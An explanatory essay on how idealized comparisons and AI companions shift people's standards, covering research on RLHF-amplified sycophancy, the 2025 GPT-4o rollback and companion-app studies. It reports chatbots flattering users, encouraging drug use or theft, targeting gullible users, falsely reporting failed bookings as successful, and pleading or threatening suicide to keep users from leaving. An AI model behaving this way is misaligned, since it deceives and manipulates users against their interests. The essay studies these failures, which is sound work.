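Beauty filters increase the number of very attractive faces that people see. ELLIS Alicante (2024) had 2,748 people rate 462 faces before and after a popular filter was applied. In the project's paper, *What is beautiful is still good*, the median gain in attractiveness was one point on a seven-point scale, and no face scored lower after filtering. Filtered people also seemed more intelligent and trustworthy. In research described by McGill University, however, moderately edited photographs scored highest, and the most heavily edited ones did about as well as the least edited, which is roughly what we would expect from peak shift.

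People can also judge by the standard of their own filtered faces. Reynolds (2025), in *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*, describes an experiment by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz with 187 adults. One group applied a face-slimming filter to themselves, another watched someone else use it, and a third used a filter that only changed colours. Those who used the slimming filter on themselves compared themselves with the filtered version more often and felt worse about their appearance. Their anti-fat attitudes towards other people were also about 11% stronger. A standard taken from someone's own image may therefore affect how they judge others, although the experiment measured general attitudes, not opinions of people the participants knew.

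Experiments with Instagram pictures show that the standard can move in both directions. In *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023) showed 226 people pictures of either conventionally ideal bodies or a diverse range of bodies for three minutes. Body dissatisfaction rose in the first group and fell in the second. Moreno-Padilla found that images of thin and fit women lowered women's satisfaction with their bodies, while plus-size images raised it. The benefit of the plus-size images would be harder to explain if attractive pictures had done harm only by putting people in a bad mood.

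The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. A meta-analysis of 77 studies, cited in *Gender differences in gaze patterns to Instagram influencer body parts*, linked images of the thin ideal to women's body dissatisfaction, with an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, and to internalization (adopting the ideal as one's own), with an effect of 0.39. Internalization is the closest measure in this research to a change of taste, though it doesn't show that the change lasts. Effects look smaller in everyday life. *Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media* followed women's ordinary use and found effects of only 0.06 to 0.09 through upward comparison, or comparison with someone who seems better off.

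Most of this research concerns how people judge themselves. *Mass Media Beauty Standards, Body Surveillance, and Relationship Satisfaction within Romantic Couples* is more relevant to how they judge their partners. Men who had internalized media standards of appearance monitored their partner's body more and were less satisfied with the relationship. But the study measured associations, and a man already unhappy with his relationship may start to find fault with his partner's looks.

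### Pornography and satisfaction over time

Research on pornography has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the studies that *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions* reviews, people who use pornography more often, particularly men, tend to report being less satisfied with their sex lives. We can't tell from this association whether the pornography use or the dissatisfaction came first.

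In one study in the same review, 1,052 Dutch adolescents answered questions three times, six months apart. Pornography use predicted lower sexual satisfaction later, and low satisfaction also predicted more pornography use. In a second Dutch panel, of 1,132 adolescents, frequent use at the start predicted lower satisfaction at the end among boys, while lower satisfaction was associated with an increase in use among girls. Pornography use and low satisfaction could each increase the other, or something else, such as loneliness or a sexual problem, could cause both.

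*Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* used a stronger design, comparing people with themselves across three waves of a couples survey. This rules out explanations based on stable differences between people, such as religion or personality. When men's use increased, their partners reported lower sexual satisfaction (β = −0.23), while women's use had no clear effect (β = −0.04). Even this design doesn't exclude reverse causation, since a couple's sex life could get worse before the man turns to pornography. The finding also concerns the partner's satisfaction, whereas a contrast effect should first lower the satisfaction of the man who watches.

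Pornography could also reduce satisfaction without raising anyone's standard. Frequent masturbation might leave a man less interested in sex with his partner, and a disagreement about pornography might upset them both. *But What's Your Partner Up to* argues that the link with relationship quality depends on how both members of a couple use pornography. If so, the viewer's private standard is probably not the only thing that matters.

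### A standard that moves

A simple model makes the idea of a moving standard precise. It resembles an account from interdependence theory, a theory of close relationships, which *Sexual Orientation and Infidelity-Related Behaviors on Social Media Sites* summarises. In that account, people are satisfied when a relationship brings many benefits at little cost and exceeds their standard of a good one. Let E be the quality of an experience and S the person's current standard:

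satisfaction = E − S

After each experience, the standard moves a fraction a of the way toward it:

new S = S + a × (E − S)

If someone starts with a standard S₀ and has n experiences of the same quality E, the standard becomes

Sₙ = E − (E − S₀) × (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose a woman's standard for conversation is 5 and a is 0.1. A conversation with her companion is worth 8, and a good conversation with a friend is worth 6.

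| Companion conversations so far | Standard | Satisfaction with the friend | Satisfaction with the companion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | +1.00 | +3.00 |
| 1 | 5.30 | +0.70 | +2.70 |
| 5 | 6.23 | −0.23 | +1.77 |
| 10 | 6.95 | −0.95 | +1.05 |
| 20 | 7.64 | −1.64 | +0.36 |

After ten conversations her standard is about 6.95, so the friend she used to enjoy now disappoints her, though the friend is just as good as before. Her satisfaction with the companion has fallen by the same amount, so the companion is still two points ahead of the friend. A rising standard can therefore make people less happy with everyone without strengthening their preference for the companion. To explain why she would choose the companion more often, we need a further assumption, perhaps that she gives up on any company that falls below her standard.

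The model predicts a full recovery if she stops using the companion and goes back to ordinary company. Her standard began at 5 because her conversations with other people average about 5, and each ordinary conversation now moves it a tenth of the remaining way back. After seven of them, her friend's conversation is again slightly better than her standard, and after 20 her satisfaction with it is about +0.76. But her standard moves only when she has new experiences, so if she deletes the app and then stays at home alone, it remains at 6.95. If her friends' company still disappoints her after many conversations, her taste has probably changed in a way that the model leaves out.

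Mixed use has a milder effect. If one in ten of her conversations is with the companion, her standard settles around 5.3, and she still finds her friend's company satisfying. Her standard usually exceeds 6 only when more than a third of her conversations are with the companion. The model gives little reason to worry about occasional users, unless a few conversations with a companion make a much deeper impression than ordinary ones.

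It also clarifies Balzarini's suggestion that a centrefold may have little effect on people who see nude pictures all the time. If a man's standard is already 7.9, ten more exposures at 8 raise it by less than 0.07, which is too little for any experiment of a practical size to detect. In that case, men who give up pornography should come to appreciate their partners more. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* describes a small experiment consistent with this. People who abstained from pornography for three weeks reported greater commitment to their partners than people who gave up their favourite food. The support is weak because commitment isn't the same as satisfaction. A better test would be to repeat the centrefold experiment with men who rarely see pornography. Until then, Balzarini's suggestion explains why the replications might have missed an effect but gives no evidence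 that there was one.

### From a picture to a partner that replies

In some ways a companion should affect people's standards more than a centrefold does. Participants in the experiments saw 16 pictures once, while some people talk to a companion every day for months. The companion also adapts to its user, so the experience may improve with use and the user's standard may keep rising as a result. It also offers attention and responsiveness, which probably matter more in a long relationship than whether a partner looks like a model.

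An AI companion is also available to a man in a way that a centrefold isn't, because he can talk to it about his day. *How attractive are your options* (2016) notes that research on alternatives to a relationship traditionally dealt with people whom someone could actually leave their partner for. A companion can raise the standard by which a man judges his wife and also give him an alternative when she falls short of it, so even a small drop in his satisfaction could have larger consequences than the same drop after looking at a picture.

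However, people may not judge friends and chatbots by the same standard, just as they don't expect a friend to multiply as fast as a phone. *The impact of social media use on appearance anxiety among college students* argues that people compare themselves more readily with peers, whose lives look attainable, than with distant celebrities. If the same is true when people compare others with one another, a user who thinks of the companion as a machine might not hold friends to its standard at all. The lip experiment gives a rough idea of what partial transfer would mean. For full lips, the shift on a different face was about a third of the shift on the same face. If companion conversations moved the standard for friends at that reduced rate, ten of them would raise it only to about 5.9, and a conversation worth 6 would still just meet it.

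A human partner can also respond, but the model leaves this out by fixing the friend's conversation at 6. A wife who learns that her husband feels unheard might listen more, or might resent the comparison and listen less. Someone who has talked through their worries with an AI companion may be better company at dinner. A picture of a stranger causes little of this, so even a perfect replication of the 1989 study would be a poor guide to a companion's net effect on a marriage.

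The failed replications weaken the analogy considerably, because the centrefold experiment was the best-known direct evidence that an idealized stranger could make people think less of someone they already love. Most of the remaining experimental support comes from how people judge faces they hardly know and their own bodies. People have years of evidence about a partner, which may protect their opinion from a brief comparison. It is less clear that this evidence would protect their opinion from months of daily conversation with an AI companion more patient than the partner. A three-week trial of sycophantic AI comes closer to testing this than any experiment with pictures.

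## How optimizing for approval produces an exaggerated social partner

Feedback training can exaggerate raters' tastes, so a slight preference for agreeable replies can produce a chatbot that agrees almost every time. Two formulas explain how, one for learning what raters like and one for acting on it.

### From a slight taste to a near-constant habit

Let r be the score that the reward model gives a reply. Developers commonly connect these scores to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability P of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

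P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a P of 50%. Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his brother's birthday. Two replies are equally good, except that one says he was right, and raters choose it 60% of the time. That reply then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, higher than the other.

The developer next tunes the chatbot for a high average reward, minus a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original model's. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so r − β × ln(new probability / original probability) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging this gives

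new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of the affirming reply by e^4.05, which is about 58. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the tuned model gives the affirming one about 58 times for every time it gives the other.

| Raters choose the affirming reply | Chatbot affirms, β = 1 | Chatbot affirms, β = 0.5 | Chatbot affirms, β = 0.1 |
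| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With β at 1, the chatbot only reproduces its raters' preferences, and with smaller values it exaggerates them. If a café owner can sell only one of two coffees and learns that 60% of customers prefer the sweeter one, he will sell that one to everyone. The tuned chatbot comes close to doing the same, although 40% of the choices favored the other option.

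So far the chatbot affirms more often but no more strongly. Suppose raters also choose a gushing reply over the affirming one 60% of the time. The gushing reply then scores 0.811 higher than the neutral one, and if the two started out equally likely, the chatbot now produces the gushing reply more than 3,000 times as often as the neutral one. A mild preference can thus lead to an extreme cue. If gushing puts raters off, its score falls and the chatbot settles on something milder.

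The result also depends on how often the original model affirms. If it does so only once in 10,000 replies, multiplying the odds by 58 still leaves affirmation below 1%. Replies also rarely differ only in whether they affirm. Suppose raters value accuracy, and a correcting reply gains 0.5 for it. It then scores 0.095 more than the affirming one, and the chatbot affirms 28% of the time. If the reward for accuracy falls to 0.3, the chatbot affirms 74% of the time. A small change in rewards can therefore reverse what the chatbot usually does.

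Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training. Tuning makes a model more sycophantic exactly when, among the original model's replies, agreement with a user's false belief is positively correlated with e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward score and β is larger when tuning is lighter. Under light tuning, this comes down to whether agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when agreeing replies score lower on average. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average score gap is about −0.11, because the large deficit in the tenth pair outweighs the small leads in the other nine. Light tuning would then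 make the model less sycophantic.

### What raters reward

Whether chatbots become sycophantic depends on how much raters like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) described pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favored truthful replies, so both pressures in the birthday example exist.

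Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user favours a wrong answer, and used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common as the number of replies grew, while on the rest it made sycophancy rarer.

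A chatbot that confirms a user's correct answer isn't flattering them, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. The paper grades three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, collected from crowdworkers at Anthropic's request; Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries.

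| Data | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable reply's share of untied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two shares in the last column are close to the 60% in the worked example. With β at 0.1, a 59% preference would become odds of about 38 to 1, and the weaker preference in Community Alignment would become odds of between 2 and 3 to 1. But the replies also differed in quality, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. The figures are therefore a rough upper limit on how much raters like flattery, and are probably too high.

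The datasets differed most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people tend to reward agreement with their mistaken beliefs. The comparison is not a proper test of the conjecture, since the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, though, companion apps that train on their own users' ratings are using the kind of feedback most likely to reward sycophancy.

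Developers often check their data by seeing whether raters agree with one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who rate under the same conditions can agree because they share a bias.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that tended to make AI judges favour sycophantic replies. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each set of instructions and, separately, with a set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, training for the original value had produced more unwarranted agreement than training for its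 opposite in all 20 cases, though the averages were close, at 39.9% and 36.9%. When the researchers used 20 randomly chosen values instead, the differences went in both directions.

That three-point difference is tiny next to odds of 58 to 1. The formula describes where tuning would end if it ran to completion, but a real training run may stop well short. The gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, the last step, and it was still widening.

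### When users supply the ratings

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the same kind of shift as the fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in the birthday example, though OpenAI published no figures.

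Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions, which it later said was the wrong decision. It started withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That explanation is plausible, but it is the company's early assessment of several changes made at once, and OpenAI hasn't reported an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

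*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of this kind of training. Language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a safety-trained chatbot on the ratings. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also told users that their bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings to replies that mentioned it.

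In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it to those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who looks only at average behaviour could easily miss this, and the standard sycophancy tests the researchers ran often missed it too.

The researchers made these users easy to identify by including background notes that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A chatbot in real use would have to detect less obvious signs, but people who confide in a companion every evening give many of them.

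### Friendliness brings agreement with it

A company might try to avoid this by rewarding a warm manner and leaving the substance of the replies alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth can be trained separately from substance. They rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten versions. The training did not use raters' preferences, so any change in accuracy came from learning to sound warm.

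On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model tells them they're right.

The models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Training three of the models the same way on replies rewritten in a cold style left their error rates roughly level or lower. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

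A company that tries only to make its companion friendlier may therefore also make it agree with more falsehoods, especially when users are unhappy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link may come from human writing, since kind people often avoid contradicting a struggling friend. If so, a developer could try to separate the two with examples of warm disagreement, perhaps from skilled therapists, though it is not known whether this would work.

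### What one agreeable conversation does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much chatbots affirm people and how this affects them. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

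In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot. The chatbot affirmed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

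This comparison had no neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The conflicts were also real ones in which nobody knew who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments avoid this uncertainty by using written scenarios in which the Reddit community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Affirmation had larger effects in those experiments, although participants were only imagining themselves in the situation. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, not changes in relationships.

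In the scenario experiments, the reply's agreement with people changed how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. Whether its tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that a human had written it. Combined with the results on warmth training, this suggests that a friendly tone does little harm in itself, but training a model to have one can change what the model tells people.

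The ratings are the most worrying result for training. People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make peace, so a developer who trains on such ratings will make those replies more common.

### Social reward hacking

In AI safety, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to companionship. In social reward hacking, an AI system uses social cues to gain short-term approval or engagement in ways that harm the user's long-term interests.

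Praising a man's business plan until he puts his savings into it would meet the definition if the praise was unearned and the plan fails. Comforting a woman after a funeral wouldn't, however highly she rates the conversation, unless it leaves her worse off later. The definition requires long-term harm, which is difficult to establish, but not intent by the system or its developer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, social cues won approval and participants were less willing immediately afterwards to repair a conflict, but the experiments can't show lasting harm.

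*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a proxy failure. A thumbs-up is a proxy for what is good for the user, much as a citation count is a proxy for a scholar's contribution, and optimizing for the proxy makes it a less reliable measure. Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated this failure in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*. Agents trained on engagement gave immediate relief without improving the simulated user's underlying loneliness. The simulation makes the logic explicit but is little evidence about people, because its designers assumed that repeated short-term comfort does harm.

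### Companions that resist goodbyes

Flattery can be an accident of training, but this is harder to believe of a companion that begs its user not to leave. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users into continuing conversations, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Kirk and colleagues note that Replika's chatbots have also discouraged people from deleting the app.

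Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" and connect it to the companies' need for profit. We can't estimate how common it is from sixteen volunteers, recruited partly through online forums. We also can't tell from a chat history why a companion wrote what it did. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction could produce a desperate plea when a user says goodbye, even if nobody asked for one. If the company then trains the model to lengthen sessions, the training will reward the plea whenever a user stays to answer it.

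Other features can't arise this way and have to be deliberately programmed. Chen and Hiniker mention an app called Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry describing their feelings about a conversation once it passes fifty exchanges. Some executives are also open about what they are selling. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive as saying of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

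A tendency that comes from training is harder to fix than a designed feature such as a journal or a notification. A company can switch off the feature, and a regulator can order it to, but to change the tendency the company has to measure it, change the rewards and train the model again. But if a company knows that its companion pleads with departing users, and leaves it that way because the pleading makes them stay longer, it has chosen the behaviour even if it never designed it.

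### Pressure in the other direction

Users accept only so much flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Annotators were also sceptical in the Community Alignment data, where they favoured the less agreeable reply by 7.7 percentage points when people made unsupported claims about themselves.

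Developers now also work against sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops tuning from making agreement more common. If the 60% preference in the worked example concerned a false belief, that penalty would be 0.405, which would exactly cancel the raters' bias. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a model tuned hard against an imperfect one may end up with forms of agreement that the detector misses.

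Complaints have a similar limitation, because people can only object to flattery they notice. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. If users vote against gushing praise but for quiet agreement, training will remove the praise and reinforce the agreement. Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they used another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. The filtering helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

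Even so, some models now show very little unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages designed to invite it. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The leading developers had released newer models by the time these results appeared, but the range shows that a chatbot can be capable without being sycophantic. On average, the models gave in most often to users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement (34%, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it).

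Agreement also rose, by an average of 7 percentage points, when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often real people receive unwarranted agreement. None of the 14 models was built for companionship, where customers pay for warmth and a good memory and companies probably have the least incentive to reduce agreement.

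## Wanting a companion more while liking it less

A company that trains a companion on ratings assumes that people will come back for what they rated highly, and they usually do. But liking, the pleasure an experience gives, is distinct from wanting, the drive to seek it again. A smoker can crave a cigarette that he expects to enjoy very little. Researchers often take such a gap between wanting and liking as a sign of dependence. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues looked for one in people who talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month.

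### How wanting separates from liking

The distinction between wanting and liking comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's experiments on rats. In the 1980s most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, and Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he did too. He could measure a rat's pleasure from its face, because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, as Robinson and Berridge recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). But they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food more but did not make them like it more.

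In 1993 Berridge and Terry Robinson turned this into a theory of addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to reminders of it, so each reminder sets off a stronger urge. The pleasure of taking it may decline or stay the same. A ten-year study of heavy drinkers found that those who became addicted wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop compulsive gambling or shopping when they take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors.

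A woman who eats more cake because she enjoys it more will probably stop when the enjoyment fades. But if her urge to eat it grows without any gain in pleasure, fading enjoyment may not stop her. This is why researchers associate the separation of wanting from liking with dependence. Dependence is far from inevitable, even with drugs. By Robinson and Berridge's figures, 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

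Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean something narrower than the everyday word. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes their explanation that it need not involve a conscious goal. In one experiment, cocaine users could choose between salt water and a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They insisted that both were placebos but kept choosing the cocaine, so a questionnaire would not have detected this kind of wanting.

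### A dial for warmth

To test whether a chatbot's warmth affects liking and wanting differently, Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed in warmth but were otherwise as similar as possible. A relationship-seeking AI shows personality, simulated feeling and interest in a continuing bond with the user. It may joke, confide in the user or claim experiences it can't have had. A relationship-avoiding AI stays formal and impersonal.

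The researchers moved a single model between these extremes with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

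The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added to the activations. Suppose three of the activations are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.1, and the matching entries in the vector are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. A λ of 0.5 changes the activations to 0.4, −0.45 and 1.0. A λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative λ pushes the model in the opposite direction.

To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

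A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector increases sycophancy as well as warmth. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the main trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Ibrahim and her colleagues found a similar side effect when they trained models for warmth. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking in the trial may therefore come from sycophancy.

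### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ from −1 to 1, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 other people had one session and were surveyed again about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are less reliable than comparisons within each.

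After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session they found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Only about half of the change came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so each changed by 3 to 4 points over the month. Participants found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

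Every Friday, participants also rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of attachment. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all the models, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Participants' sense that the AI understood them was also 10 points higher with relationship-seeking models, but it fell by 1.7 points a week across all the models, and again faster with the warmer ones.

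Giving the chatbot a memory made no significant difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, even though memory looks like one of a companion's main advantages over a forgetful friend. People noticed when the chatbot had a memory, but even among chatbots without one, they rated the relationship-seeking models 13 points more personalised than the others. A warm manner can apparently create some of the impression of being remembered.

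The researchers also tested behaviour at the end of the month by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the AI or finish the study at once. Saying goodbye took extra time, and 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, which would put the single-session rate near 28%. But relationship-seeking models did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones, because the coldest model also got many. Of the people who said goodbye to that model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the others. People may say goodbye partly out of politeness, curiosity or hope that a cold partner will finally warm up.

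The most direct evidence on preference drift comes from Kirk and colleagues, who asked participants before and after the month how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Allowing for their earlier answers, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models scored 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones. Emotional topics raised the score by 7.5 points compared with policy debates. Neither effect was statistically significant a month after a single session. Unlike the population surveys, the study tracked changes in the same people's stated inclination and compared them across randomly assigned groups. The change is modest, though, and some of the gap between groups may come from cold models putting people off.

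### Who showed the pattern

Averages can hide differences between people, so the researchers estimated whether each participant's liking (likeability and engagingness) and wanting (separation distress) went up or down over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard wanting the AI more while liking it less as a sign that dependency is forming, and 23% of people showed this pattern. Nearly twice as many wanted it more and liked it more. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so about 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting still tended to move together, even though their averages diverged.

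Relationship-seeking models made it more common for people to want the companion more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies a rise from about 21% to 25%. The implied rise is larger, from about 18% to 27%, when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model are compared with those who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Roughly a fifth of people therefore showed the pattern even with a relationship-avoiding model. The classification counts any upward or downward trend, however slight, so it probably includes many people whose feelings barely changed.

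Over the month, the researchers found no discernible gain in psychosocial health, which they measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The effects of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health. The margin of error was at most 0.06 either way, so the trial would have detected even a fairly small benefit or harm. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the others, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

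People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy debaters were slightly better off. If the two studies are comparable, discussing emotional topics did no harm, but debating policy might have been a better use of the time.

### Why the warmest model did not win

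More warmth increased engagement and attachment only up to a point. The model at λ = 0.5 was the most engaging and the most like a friend, and it produced the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship. People liked the model at λ = 1 less and were less attached to it. The preliminary study suggests that this wasn't because its replies were less coherent. Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they go beyond what people expect from a machine.

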